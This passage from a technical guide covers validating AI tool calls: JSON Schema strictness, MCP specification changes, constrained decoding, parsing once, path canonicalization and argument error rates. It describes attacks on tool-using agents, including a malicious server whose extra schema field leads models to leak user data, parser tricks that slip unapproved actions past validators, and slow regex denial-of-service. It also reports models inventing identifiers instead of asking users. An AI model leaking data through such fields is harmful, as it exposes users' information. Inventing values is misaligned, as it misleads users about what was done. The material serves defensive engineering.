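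A condition on a missing field counts as satisfied. If a schema tests whether `format` is `csv` and the call has no `format`, the validator applies the rules for CSV files. Making the field required prevents this.

### Coercion and defaults

A validator in the strict sense does not change the call, but many libraries also alter it. *Type coercion* converts a value to the type the schema requires, as in the earlier lossless repair of `"12"`. Even lossless conversion makes the accepted set larger than *A*, because the system also accepts every value it can convert into a valid one.

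Components also differ in when they convert values. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, sent the same 24 unusual inputs to two official MCP software kits. One kit turned `"12"` into 12 and accepted integers above 2<sup>53</sup>, the point beyond which many programs lose digits. The other kit rejected both. The kits differed on 21 of the 22 inputs that at least one of them accepted. Because 20 of the inputs were oversized integers, that figure overstates the variety of the differences, but even one kind of difference can make a call work on one server and fail on another.

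Converted values, like other repairs, need to be validated again. If a library converted a `max_pages` of `null` to 0, and the executor treated 0 as "no limit", a missing value would cause a complete export. A minimum of 1 prevents this if the validator applies it to the converted number.

Defaults can add arguments that the model didn't write. The `default` keyword is an annotation, so a plain validator ignores it, but other components fill in the value when the model leaves the field out. Suppose the schema for `export_report` gives `max_pages` a default of 20, but the executor exports every page when the field is missing. If the report has 200 pages, Dana receives 20 when a component fills in the default and all 200 when none does.

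Models regularly trigger this difference. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave six commercial models a tool with an optional field that had a default, and five omitted the field in all 40 of their calls. One component should therefore fill in all the defaults, and the validator should check the completed call. Making the field required also removes the ambiguity, but the model may then invent a value.

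### Two schemas for `export_report`

The first schema repeats the hurried declaration without its descriptions and adds `max_pages`:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "report_id":   { "type": "string" },
    "output_file": { "type": "string" },
    "format":      { "type": "string" },
    "recipient":   { "type": "string" },
    "note":        { "type": "string" },
    "max_pages":   { "type": "integer" }
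  },
  "required": ["report_id", "output_file", "format", "recipient", "note"]
}
```

The strict version moves the limits from the descriptions into constraints, closes the object, and makes the file's ending agree with its format:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "report_id":   { "type": "string", "maxLength": 8,
                     "pattern": "^R-[0-9]{6}$" },
    "output_file": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 64,
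                     "pattern": "^[a-z0-9-]+\\.(pdf|csv)$" },
    "format":      { "enum": ["pdf", "csv"] },
    "recipient":   { "type": "string", "maxLength": 254,
                     "pattern": "^[^@\\s]+@[^@\\s]+$" },
    "note":        { "type": "string", "maxLength": 500 },
    "max_pages":   { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 200 }
  },
  "required": ["report_id", "output_file", "format", "recipient", "note"],
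  "additionalProperties": false,
  "if":   { "properties": { "format": { "const": "csv" } } },
  "then": { "properties": { "output_file": { "pattern": "\\.csv$" } } },
  "else": { "properties": { "output_file": { "pattern": "\\.pdf$" } } }
}
```

In JSON, a doubled backslash stands for a single one. The pattern for `output_file` doesn't allow slashes, which keeps the file in its folder. Model providers' strict modes support only some of these keywords, so a developer may have to send the model a simpler schema and keep this one for the validator.

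Each example below changes one thing in the correct call from earlier, which sends Dana the September report as a PDF. In every example, the tool's e-mail code acts on every field it receives, the covering note has room for 500 characters, and neither validator converts types.

| Change to the correct call | Can the tool process it safely? | Loose schema | Strict schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
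| Adds an undeclared `cc` field with the all-staff address | No | **Accepts** | Rejects (`additionalProperties`) |
| `max_pages` is the text `"12"` | No | Rejects (`type`) | Rejects (`type`) |
| `format` is `docx` | No | **Accepts** | Rejects (`enum`) |
| `note` has 40,000 characters | No | **Accepts** | Rejects (`maxLength`) |
| `format` is `csv`, but the file name still ends in `.pdf` | No | **Accepts** | Rejects (`then`) |
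| `output_file` is `September sales.pdf` | Yes | Accepts | **Rejects** (`pattern`) |
| `recipient` is a stranger's address | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |

Bold type marks the errors. The loose schema wrongly accepts four calls, and the strict schema wrongly rejects one. Each call was chosen to show a particular rule, so these counts aren't error rates.

The developer could avoid the wrongful rejection by allowing capitals and spaces in file names. A better solution is to remove `output_file` and let the executor build the name from the report number and the format. The model then has one fewer value to get wrong, and the rule about file endings becomes unnecessary.

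Both schemas accept the stranger's address, which lies in *P*, so by the definition above neither makes an error.

### How strict deployed schemas are

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz surveyed the schemas of 5,778 tools on 106 MCP servers. These were the 100 most-used servers from Smithery, a public registry, and six official reference servers. Every schema, "as the registry serves it", accepted undeclared fields at the top level.

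| Property of the schema | Share of servers | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Open at the top level | 100% | 100% |
| Doesn't state its JSON Schema version | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| Gives at least one field a default | 60.4% | 10.7% |
| Combines or reuses subschemas (`oneOf`, `anyOf`, `allOf`, `$ref`) | 23.6% | 2.0% |

The qualification about the registry is important because a result this uniform suggests a common cause, such as popular libraries that generate open schemas, or a registry that drops the closing keyword when it republishes schemas. The survey also doesn't report how many fields have an `enum`, a range or a length limit, so some of these open schemas may still restrict the values of their fields.

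The effect of an open schema depends on what happens to the extra field. The official MCP kits discard undeclared fields before they reach the tool, so the `cc` field would do nothing there. But some gateways (programs that relay calls between a model provider and a tool) forward every field.

In a study of 4,693 distinct schemas, 558 (11.9%) led to different results depending on which component read them. Default values caused 541 of these disagreements. In the other 17, validators disagreed on whether the schema itself was valid.

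The study also tested the effect of closing a schema, using a malicious server that copied known tools and added one field to each. Models filled that field with the user's data. The validator let these calls through because it was checking them against the original schemas, which were open. When those schemas were closed, it denied every call that carried the extra field, including 74 to a file-reading tool and 133 to ten other tools. This works only if the application keeps its own approved copy of each schema, because the malicious server's copy declares the extra field.

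### What changed in MCP

Until late 2025, MCP didn't specify which version of JSON Schema its tools used. Some implementations defaulted to 2020-12 and others to the older draft-07, so a client and a server could get different results when validating the same call. Hungerford (2025), in *Establish JSON Schema 2020-12 as Default Dialect for MCP* (SEP-1613), proposed that schemas that name no version default to 2020-12, and MCP adopted this in its November 2025 specification. Since 99.8% of surveyed tools name no version, the default applies to nearly all of them.

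Simple schemas work the same way in JSON Schema draft-07 and 2020-12. But 2020-12 uses `dependentRequired` and `dependentSchemas` in place of draft-07's `dependencies` keyword, which a newer validator may ignore. The validator would then fail to enforce a rule between two fields, without reporting an error. Servers that rely on draft-07 should name it in the schema's `$schema` field.

SEP-1613 also listed four valid schemas for a tool that takes no arguments, three of which accept undeclared fields. The July 2026 specification keeps two of the four and recommends the one that rejects undeclared fields, but only for tools without parameters. On the same page, every example tool with parameters has a schema that accepts undeclared fields, so a developer who copies one starts with a looser schema.

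The other change concerns which keywords a tool's schema may use. McBride and Hungerford (2026), in *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12*, describe the old definition as allowing only `type`, `properties` and `required` at the top level of a tool's input schema. Read literally, this excluded `additionalProperties`, although Hungerford had used it at the top level in SEP-1613. The uncertainty may be one reason open schemas are so common. Their proposal, SEP-2106, allows the full 2020-12 vocabulary, provided the arguments still form an object. Older clients may fail to validate schemas that use the added keywords.

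The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, welcomes the richer schemas. It compares tools that rely on prose descriptions to early web services whose documentation was their only specification. More expressive schemas are also easier to get wrong, as an example in SEP-2106 shows. A search tool takes either an `id` or a `name`:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "oneOf": [
    { "properties": { "id": { "type": "string" } }, "required": ["id"] },
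    { "properties": { "name": { "type": "string" } }, "required": ["name"] }
  ]
}
```

A call with a valid `id` and a valid `name` fits both branches, so `oneOf` rejects it, as intended. But if the `id` in that call is invalid, such as the number 5, the call fits only the second branch, which doesn't mention `id`, so the validator accepts it.

Adding `additionalProperties: false` at the top level makes the schema reject every call, so *A* is now the empty set. The keyword forbids any field not declared beside it, even one declared inside `oneOf`, so a call with `id` or `name` fails. An empty call fails too, because both branches require a field. A correct version declares both fields at the top level, sets `additionalProperties: false` there, and uses `oneOf` only to require exactly one of them. Testing a schema with a few good and bad calls before release, as in the table for `export_report`,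 quickly exposes both mistakes.

### Attacks on the validator

A validator processes untrusted input, so an attacker may try to make it hang (a *denial-of-service* attack). The attack can come through the arguments or, if the tool belongs to someone else, through the schema.

Slow regular expressions are a risk even when the developer wrote the schema. Many matching programs *backtrack*: after a failure, they return to an earlier point and try another way of dividing the text. The pattern `^([a-z]+)+$` contains one repetition inside another, so there are 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> ways to divide a run of *n* letters into groups. If the text ends in a character that doesn't fit, a backtracking program may try every division before it reports that the text doesn't match. For 30 letters, that is about 537 million attempts. The pattern `^[a-z]+$` accepts the same strings and needs only one pass.

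Setting `maxLength` alongside the pattern may not help, because a validator that reports all errors at once will still run the pattern on a string that is too long. Limiting the size of the whole call before validation is safer, as is using a regular expression engine such as Google's RE2, whose running time grows linearly with the length of the text.

Remote references are dangerous when the schema comes from outside. The `$ref` keyword lets a schema reuse a definition from elsewhere in the same document or from a web address. If a validator fetched these addresses automatically, a malicious tool could make the application request pages from inside the company's network or download an enormous file. The Model Context Protocol therefore forbids automatic fetching. Software may offer it as an option that is off by default, preferably with a list of permitted hosts, time limits and size limits.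 When a validator can't resolve a reference, it should reject the schema, because ignoring the reference would remove a constraint and enlarge *A*.

A schema can also require a lot of computation without any external references. If a schema has 31 definitions and each one except the last applies the next one twice, a simple validator would evaluate the last definition 2<sup>30</sup> times, more than a billion, for a single value. The specification suggests limiting the depth of a schema, the number of its subschemas or the time for each validation. A time limit would stop this example, but a limit on subschemas would miss it if each subschema were counted only once, as written in the document.

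Deeply nested arguments can also exhaust a program's memory, and the schema can't prevent this if the parser fails before the validator starts. The arguments of `export_report` form a single flat object, so the application can set a very low nesting limit in the parser without rejecting any legitimate call.

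## Where the check is made, and on which copy of the call

Three programs on the path of a tool call can apply a strict schema. The *decoder*, the part of the provider's software that turns a model's output probabilities into text, can keep the model from writing a call that doesn't fit the schema. A gateway, which relays calls between model and tool, can reject a bad call before it reaches the tool. The tool can also reject it just before the executor runs.

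| | Decoder | Gateway | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The model provider | The company that runs the assistant | The tool's developer |
| Which calls it covers | Calls from that provider's models with strict mode on | Calls that the company routes through it | Every call that reaches the tool |
| What it can check | The schema keywords that the provider supports | The full schema, the user's identity, company policy | The full schema and live data, such as the report archive |
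| What follows a bad value | The model has to write something else | The model gets an error message | The model gets an error message |

AWS places these checks at different levels of its five-level security scale. Level 2 includes validation in the tool's own code, level 3 includes a constraint at the decoder, and level 4 includes a gateway that refuses every call unless a written policy permits it. It makes sense to combine these checks, because each covers calls or rules that another misses.

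### How constrained decoding works

A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the decoder picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. *Constrained decoding* limits the choice to tokens that keep the output within the schema. It has three steps:

1. Before the model writes anything, the provider's software compiles the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules describing every text that fits.
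2. At each position, the decoder works out which tokens could still lead to a complete, valid text. It *masks* all the others by setting their probabilities to zero.
3. The decoder scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, samples a token, and goes back to step 2.

According to Anthropic's guide *Structured outputs*, the first request with a new schema is slower because the schema must be compiled into a grammar, which Anthropic then keeps for 24 hours after its last use. If compiling takes longer than 180 seconds, the request fails.

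Suppose a user asks for the September report as a Word document, which `export_report` can't produce. The schema sent to the model lists `format` first, and the model has written `{"format": "`. If each format name is a single token, the next step might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

| Next token | Before masking | Fits the schema? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `docx` | 0.60 | No | 0 |
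| `pdf` | 0.25 | Yes | 0.83 |
| `csv` | 0.05 | Yes | 0.17 |
| `PDF` | 0.05 | No | 0 |
| All others | 0.05 | No | 0 |

The two allowed tokens have a combined probability of 0.30, so the decoder divides each of their probabilities by 0.30. If it samples `pdf`, the grammar then allows only a closing quotation mark. (With a real vocabulary, the token `p` would also survive the mask, because `df` could follow it.)

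The resulting call is valid but wrong. Without the constraint, the model would probably have written `docx`, the validator would have rejected it, and the model would have received an error message with an instruction to ask the user. Strict mode prevents the malformed argument, but it also prevents the error that would have revealed the problem. A capable model may avoid this by reading the schema and telling the user that Word isn't available, unless the developer has used a setting that forces it to call the tool.

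Masking can also distort the choice between valid values, because it only checks whether a token can lead to a valid text, without accounting for how probable that text is. Suppose the schema allows `csv` and `pdf` but not `png`, each token is a single letter, and the model gives `png` a probability of 0.5, `csv` 0.4 and `pdf` 0.1. The first letter is `p` with probability 0.6, and the grammar then allows only `d`, so the model writes `pdf` 60% of the time. If a validator instead rejected `png` and the model sampled again from the same probabilities, it would end up with `csv` 80% of the time.

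### What the providers guarantee

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* promises that the tool's name is always valid and that the arguments strictly follow the schema. OpenAI recommends always turning strict mode on and says calls will then "reliably adhere" to the schema. Google's announcement *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* says its version can "guarantee adherence to a specific schema". That version applies to the model's replies, which developers can also use as inputs for tools.

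These guarantees cover only the keywords that a provider supports. For the strict `export_report` schema, OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Anthropic's guide give this picture:

| Rule in the schema | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| `enum` for `format` | Supported | Supported, but capitals may differ |
| `pattern` for three of the strings | Supported | Supported if the pattern is simple |
| `minimum` and `maximum` for `max_pages` | Supported | Not supported |
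| `maxLength` for `note` | Not on the list of supported keywords | Not supported |
| `max_pages` as an optional field | Must be required, but may be `null` | Supported, up to 24 optional fields per request |
| `additionalProperties: false` | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| `if`, `then` and `else` | Not on the list of supported keywords | Not on the list of supported keywords |

OpenAI drops support for `pattern`, `minimum` and `maximum` in *fine-tuned* models, which customers have trained further on their own data. LangChain, a framework that connects applications to models, has a reference page titled *response schema*. For Google's Gemini models, the page lists shared definitions, `anyOf`, number ranges and array lengths as features that Google's software kit handles. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz sent a schema containing `oneOf`, both Gemini and OpenAI's strict mode refused all 80 requests.

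Neither provider can therefore enforce the rule that the file's extension must match its format. Listing `format` before `output_file` may help, because OpenAI's models write fields in the schema's order and will have written the format before they name the file.

An unsupported keyword usually causes an error that the developer will notice, but leaving out the `strict` option can hide the problem. When it is left out, OpenAI's newer Responses interface tries to convert the schema to fit strict mode. If it can't, it falls back to best effort and returns `strict: false` in its response. The older Chat Completions interface doesn't use strict mode unless the developer turns it on.

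Anthropic's SDKs contain helpers that remove unsupported limits from a schema and add them to the field descriptions. Some helpers then check the model's reply against the original schema, but others don't. Without that check, the limits on `max_pages` are again only hints, as they were in the hurried declaration.

### Refusals and unfinished calls

Strict mode can also fail even when every keyword is supported. If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal may not match the schema. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field, and Anthropic sets the stop reason to `refusal`.

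Differences in capitalization are a smaller problem. Anthropic warns that Claude may return an `enum` value with the wrong capitalization, without an error or special stop reason, and advises developers to ignore case when comparing these values. A validator with an exact `enum` will reject such a value unless other code first corrects the capitalization, which loses no information. OpenAI also turns strict mode off for calls from a fine-tuned model when it makes several in one turn.

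Output can also stop before the call is complete, because a grammar guarantees only that the text so far can become a valid call. Ted Sanders of OpenAI explained in 2024, in remarks that Willison quotes, that a confused model can keep producing technically valid output until it reaches the token limit. This can happen in a string field such as `note` when the provider doesn't enforce `maxLength`, because the grammar then never forces a closing quotation mark.

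An unfinished call can look complete if a program uses a lenient parser, which closes an incomplete object so that an application can show arguments while the model is still writing. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut off an object in the middle of the number 12, one of LangChain's parsers returned 1. In `export_report`, `max_pages` comes last, so a call cut off in the middle of that value would already contain the five required fields. The repaired call would pass the strict schema, and Dana would receive one page instead of twelve. The application should therefore check why the output stopped before it reads the arguments, and discard any call that ended at the token limit.

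### Why a valid value may be an invented one

Under strict mode, the model has to fill in a required field even if nothing in the conversation supplies the value. It can't leave out `report_id` or write "the September one". Once it has started the call, it has to write `R-` followed by six digits, and the grammar accepts any six digits.

Models often fill a required field whose value they don't have. In Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's tests from November 2026, three models received a file-reading tool with a required field, `encoding`, for which the task gave no value. In 24 of 25 trials, the models filled the field, always with `utf-8`. That guess was sensible because most text files use this encoding, but there is no similar default for a report number.

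OpenAI warns in its guide that the model always tries to follow the schema, so it can invent content when the input is unrelated to the schema. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty parameters in that case, which works only if the schema allows an empty value.

One solution is to give the model a slightly looser schema than the validator's. The model's copy allows `report_id` to be a report number or `null`, and its description includes an instruction to write `null` if the number is unknown. The validator rejects `null` and returns an error message with instructions to search the archive or ask the user. The model might still invent a number, but the grammar no longer forces it to.

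Anthropic's performance advice can make the problem worse. Each optional field roughly doubles the size of part of the grammar, so Anthropic recommends making fields required where possible. This is reasonable for `max_pages`, because the model can write the default of 20. But when the model has to find out a value, requiring the field without allowing `null` saves some computation but encourages the model to invent one.

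Making fields required has one clear benefit, since models often omit optional fields and components then apply different defaults. In the November tests, every call made with OpenAI's strict mode was complete, so this difference disappeared.

There is little evidence about the overall effect on accuracy. OpenAI also lets developers write their own grammars, and warns that a complex one can lead a model to produce long or repetitive text that is valid but has the wrong meaning. It recommends simpler grammars and worked examples in the prompt, but gives no figures. Developers can measure the effect for their own tool by running the same requests with strict mode on and off and counting how many calls have the correct values, not just how many pass.

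### Why the tool must still validate

OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise strict mode as removing the need to validate and retry. That claim is fair for an application that uses one provider, needs only supported keywords, and handles refusals and unfinished output separately. The Python and JavaScript examples in Google's *Structured outputs* still validate the model's reply, even though the model has already received the schema.

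A tool should validate every call, even if the decoder has constrained it. The provider may not have enforced `maxLength` or the rule about file endings. Anthropic allows only 20 strict tools per request and advises developers to reserve strict mode for the critical ones, so some calls will be unconstrained. An MCP server may also receive calls from many applications that use different models, and the server can't tell from a call whether strict mode was on. A check at a gateway is also insufficient if other programs can bypass the gateway and call the tool directly.

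Strict mode is still useful in front of a validator, mainly because it prevents many rejections and the retries that follow. If a company has to choose one place for the check, the tool's own code is the best place, since it covers every call and can check arguments against live data.

### Running the call that passed the check

A check at the right place can still fail if the executor parses the call differently from the validator. Several programs may parse a call on its way to the executor, including the provider's API, a gateway, an SDK and the agent framework. OpenAI, for example, returns the arguments as JSON text inside a string, which later programs have to parse again.

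The IETF's JSON standard, RFC 8259, recommends but doesn't require that field names in an object be unique, and it doesn't specify how to handle a repeated name. If an object contains `max_pages` twice, first with 12 and then with 20, JavaScript keeps 20, while another parser may keep 12 or reject the object. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that such differences can lead a validator and an executor to interpret the same call differently.

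All the parsers in the study agreed on ordinary inputs, but 43 of 55 pairs of deployed parsers disagreed on at least one of 22 inputs with repeated or altered field names. Fixing the pairs one at a time is unreliable. When the maintainers of MCP's Go SDK replaced a parser that ignored case in field names, the new parser disagreed with others in a different way until a later version fixed it.

The better solution is to parse the call once and run the result:

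1. Wait until the call is complete, then parse its text.
2. Reject anything that parsers might read in more than one way. This includes repeated field names, names that differ only in capitals, and numbers that change when a program reads and rewrites them.
3. Fill in the defaults and validate the completed call.
4. Build a new object that contains only the declared fields, and give that object to the executor.

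In outline, the code for `export_report` could look like this:

```python
call = parse_once(text)              # rejects repeated names
call = fill_defaults(call, schema)
validate(call, schema)               # stops here if a rule is broken
request = ExportRequest(call)        # copies declared fields only
run_export(request)                  # never receives the original text
```

The parser in the first line must be chosen or configured carefully, because many standard parsers accept repeated names in a JSON object. Python's standard parser, for example, keeps the last value unless the developer adds a check. Go's newer package, `encoding/json/v2`, rejects repeated names by default.

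With a closed schema, the validator rejects undeclared fields before the program copies the declared ones. Copying only the declared fields still protects the tool if somebody later opens the schema by mistake. Silently dropping undeclared fields is less safe than rejecting them, because it hides misspelt optional fields such as `max_page`.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared several designs on 7,412 crafted inputs. With one pairing of validator and executor, 361 inputs led to an unapproved action without a defence. Strict validation reduced the count only to 352, because the executor still parsed the original text. When the validator parsed the call once but forwarded the original text, the count stayed at 361. It fell to zero when the executor ran the object the validator had checked, and this design blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls.

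The researchers designed both the inputs and the remedy, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Their prototype also doesn't check types or follow `oneOf` and `anyOf`, so it still needs an ordinary validator. But the comparison supports the basic rule, because both designs that left the executor to parse the original text failed to stop most of the inputs that had succeeded without any defence.

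Rejecting repeated names should block very few calls. In the study's 195 trials where the model's raw text was visible, no model wrote a repeated name into a call, even though the prompts encouraged it.

Some tools accept JSON text inside a string argument, which the server parses later. Of the surveyed tools, 24 did this, and it was documented only in their descriptions. The program should parse this text along with the rest of the call and check it against a schema for that text. Declaring the field as an object avoids the second layer of JSON.

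If the validator runs in a gateway and the executor on another machine, the gateway has to turn the checked object back into text to send it. It should use a *canonical form*, an agreed format in which each name appears once per object and each number can be written in only one way. It can add a message authentication code, computed with a key it shares with the executor, so that the executor can detect any later change. The code should also cover the call's identifier, so that nobody can attach the approval to a different call.

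Approval screens and logs should use the same object that the executor receives. A person who approves an export needs to see those arguments, and a log that records only the arguments as the validator parsed them can't show that the executor did something else.

### Who controls the schema

The rules above assume that the schema is sound. With MCP, the server supplies the schema, so an untrusted server can declare an extra field to collect the user's data, as in the earlier test of closed schemas. A call that fills this field will pass even a strict check against that schema.

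Someone therefore has to review a server's schemas before an agent uses them. The reviewer should ask what each field is for, what data the model might put in it, and what any default value does. The reviewer should also check the descriptions, because the model reads them along with the schema.

The application then has to *pin* the approved version, which means storing a copy and refusing any changed version until somebody has reviewed it. AWS recommends doing a documented security review of tools and the MCP servers that host them, then registering them with a pinned version, a data classification and an expiry date for the review. It also warns against a registry that is only a document, because agents can still find and use unreviewed tools unless a gateway or client enforces the list.

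The developer should give the model the pinned copy of the schema and derive the validator's rules from that same copy. If the model receives a newer schema straight from the server, it may fill in fields that the validator's rules don't include. The drawback of pinning is that a harmless update that adds a required field will make the server reject calls until the company approves the new version, though this failure is at least visible.

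Even a company's own schema can stop matching the code that uses it. To prevent this, OpenAI recommends generating the schema from the program's data types, or adding an automated test that flags a change to one without the other. Its SDKs have been able to convert data types to schemas since 2024, according to *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*.

Developers should also be careful about what they put in a schema. An `enum` that lists a clinic's patients, for example, would send their names to the provider. Anthropic stores schemas separately from messages, without the same protection for health data, and forbids such data in field names, `enum` values and patterns.

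Pinning a tool's schema doesn't stop the operator of a remote server from changing what the tool does with the values it receives, so the review has to cover the operator as well as the schema.

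## Mistakes models make without an attacker

Even when a validator checks the right copy of a call against a sound schema, it stops only some of the model's mistakes, which range from leaving out a bracket to asking for the wrong year's report. The table gives an example of each common kind in a call to `export_report`, using the strict schema from earlier.

| Mistake | Example | What catches it |
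|---|---|---|
| Broken JSON | The final brace is missing | The parser, before validation starts |
| Missing field | There is no `recipient` | The list of required fields |
| Invented field | The call adds `"priority": "high"` | The closed schema |
| Wrong type | `max_pages` is `"twelve"` | A type |
| Unknown option | `format` is `docx` | A rule on the value (`enum`) |
| Swapped fields | The covering note is in `recipient` and Dana's address is in `note` | A rule on the value (`pattern`) |
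| Invented identifier | `report_id` is `R-730114`, and no such report exists | Only a lookup in the archive |
| Wrong unit | The user wants 12 double-sided sheets, and `max_pages` is 12 instead of 24 | Nothing |
| Wrong date | The user wants this September's report, and the model gives the number of last year's | Nothing |

Models tend to get field names wrong when they aren't given the schema. In the experiments for *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, the prompt described the tools but left out their schemas. Some models wrote `duration` where the tool expected `duration_minutes`, and some copied the placeholder `param` from the sample call.

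A format rule catches a covering note swapped with an e-mail address only because the two look different. If a payment tool has separate fields for the paying and receiving accounts, swapping them breaks no rule, and looking up the accounts doesn't reveal the mistake because both exist. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, tested a related mistake, in which a call names one tool but carries the arguments of another. Of 400 such calls, 61 (about 15%) passed the schema check, because tools for similar jobs shared field names and types. With a catalogue modelled on real tools, whose tools shared fewer field names, only 1.5% passed.

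Models often invent identifiers, partly because they seldom ask for missing values. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, describes an experiment in which users left out a value that the tool required. The models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for it. Strict mode can make this worse because its grammar may force the model to fill in the field.

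A range check catches a wrong unit only if the resulting number falls outside the range. Putting the unit in the field's name, as in `duration_minutes`, helps the model but gives the validator nothing to check. The software can also be at fault. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes valid calls that did the wrong thing because the code between the model and the tool had changed what the arguments meant. In 82 of the study's 335 failures, a tool accepted, translated or ran an action without checking that it was valid, had the right arguments and suited the program's current state.

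### Typing errors and model errors

Many programs already check for people's typing mistakes. Justin Poehnelt argues in *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents* that models need other checks. He built a command-line tool (a program controlled by typed commands) for Google Workspace, Google's office software, and designed it mainly for AI agents. The essay is a practitioner's account and gives no error rates.

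A typing error usually produces a string that is close to the intended one and means nothing, so the program can't find the file and reports an error. A model is more likely to write something that would be correct somewhere else, such as in a web address or a piece of program code. The tool may then act on it. Poehnelt describes these cases:

- **Query parameters inside identifiers.** A model may write `fileId?fields=name` where the tool expects only a file's identifier. In a web address, a question mark starts a list of options and `#` points to a part of the page. If the tool inserted this value into an address, the extra text would change the request. Poehnelt's tool rejects identifiers that contain either character.
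- **Text encoded twice.** Web addresses replace special characters with a percent sign and a code, so a space becomes `%20`. Models often do this in advance. If the tool then encodes the value again, `Q3%20sales` becomes `Q3%2520sales`, and the server looks for a file with `%20` in its name. The tool rejects identifiers that contain a percent sign, and it encodes path segments itself when it builds the address.
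- **Control characters.** These are invisible characters, such as tabs and null characters, that a person might paste by accident and a model can generate. The tool rejects every character with a code below 32.
- **Paths that leave the permitted folder.** People rarely type such a path by mistake, but a model can invent one. The tool reduces each output path to its canonical form and confines all output to the folder in which it is running.

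The rule on control characters suits the `report_id` and `output_file` fields of `export_report` but not `note`, because a covering note may need line breaks, which have codes below 32. The rule also misses invisible characters with higher codes, such as the zero-width space. Control characters appear in JSON as escape sequences, so the check has to run on the parsed value, not the raw text.

The pattern `^R-[0-9]{6}$` makes most of these rules unnecessary for `report_id`, because it allows only "R-" followed by six digits. A list of forbidden characters blocks only the ones the developer thought of. Poehnelt's tool passes on identifiers for many Google services, so a single narrow pattern presumably wouldn't have worked.

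Spelling correction is another technique that works worse for models than for people. Iyer tested a program that accepted any tool name within one edit of a real one, and it let through about a third of the invented names. A person who mistypes a command usually meant the nearest real one, but a model's invented name may refer to a different action.

### Why a path needs a canonical form

One file can have many paths. In most systems `..` means "the folder above", so `drafts/../september-sales.pdf` and `september-sales.pdf` lead to the same place. The strict schema avoids the issue by forbidding slashes in `output_file`. But suppose a new version of `export_report` lets the model save files in subfolders of `/srv/exports`. The pattern then has to allow slashes, and the tool has to work out where each path leads. It should do so in this order:

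1. *Decode* the value, so that `%2e` becomes the full stop it stands for.
2. *Resolve* the path. Join it to `/srv/exports`, apply every `..`, and follow any links to other folders. The result is the path's canonical form.
3. *Test* whether the result lies inside `/srv/exports`.

If the tool tests the path before resolving it, it tests the string `/srv/exports/drafts/../../september-sales.pdf`. This begins with the permitted folder, so it passes, but the file ends up in `/srv`. If the tool resolves the path before decoding it, it treats `%2e%2e` as an ordinary folder name. The path passes the test, then leads out of the folder when a later component decodes it.

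The test also has to compare whole folder names. `/srv/exports-old/sales.pdf` begins with the same letters as the permitted folder but lies outside it.

The tool has to decode a value exactly as many times as the components after it would. `%252e` becomes `%2e` after one round of decoding and a full stop only after two. Rejecting percent signs, as Poehnelt's tool does in identifiers, avoids the problem and does little harm here because the model can choose another file name. The executor should then write to the resolved path and never reuse the original text. An attacker can exploit the same confusions by choosing the path deliberately.

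### Checking values against live data

Code can catch an invented identifier by looking it up before the tool runs. *SpatialCraft* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, counts references to nonexistent objects as validation failures, along with missing arguments and wrong types.

How many errors such a lookup catches depends on how the identifiers are spread. If the archive numbers its reports in order and has reached R-004821, every lower number may belong to a real report, so an identifier with a wrong digit will often pass. If the archive had instead picked 4,821 numbers at random from the million that six digits allow, a random wrong number would match a real report about once in 207 tries.

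A developer who can't change the numbering can add a field for the report's title and reject the call if the title and number don't match. This catches a wrong digit, but it doesn't help if the model picks the wrong report, such as last year's, and copies its title and number correctly.

A lookup can also use past calls. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that records the values each tool received in earlier harmless runs and compares new calls with them. It covers fields whose values come from a limited or slowly changing pool, such as recipients, accounts and file references, but not message texts or web addresses, which change with every call. For `export_report`, it would cover `recipient` but not `note`. An unknown recipient may be a new customer, so it is a reason to ask the user, not proof of a mistake.

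Another option is to ask a second model whether a value fits the conversation. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested how well four such judges ranked correct arguments above wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The judges scored between 40 and 49 when they couldn't see where a value had come from, and between 98 and 100 when they could. A judge can't assess a value such as `R-004821`, for example, without the search result that contained it.

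### How often models make these mistakes

Broken JSON is now rare. *Brief Is Better* (2026) found it in at most 3% of outputs, even from small models. Other violations of the schema are also uncommon in strong models, but wrong values are not. *MCP-Bench* (2025) gave 20 models tasks on 28 real MCP servers and measured both:

| Model | Calls that fit the schema | Accuracy of arguments (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
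| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 0.75 |
| o3 | 99.9% | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 98.3% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 0.31 |

The accuracy figures are averages of scores given by another language model, based partly on whether the arguments were complete. A figure of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the calls were wrong.

A benchmark with newer models gives actual error rates. Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *PluginEval*, used 2,500 requests in Chinese that each required at least one tool call. A request counted as failed if any argument was wrong. The table shows the share of requests that failed because of an argument:

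| Model | Wrong date or time | Missing argument | Other wrong value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.0% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4% | 3.7% | 5.4% | 18.5% |
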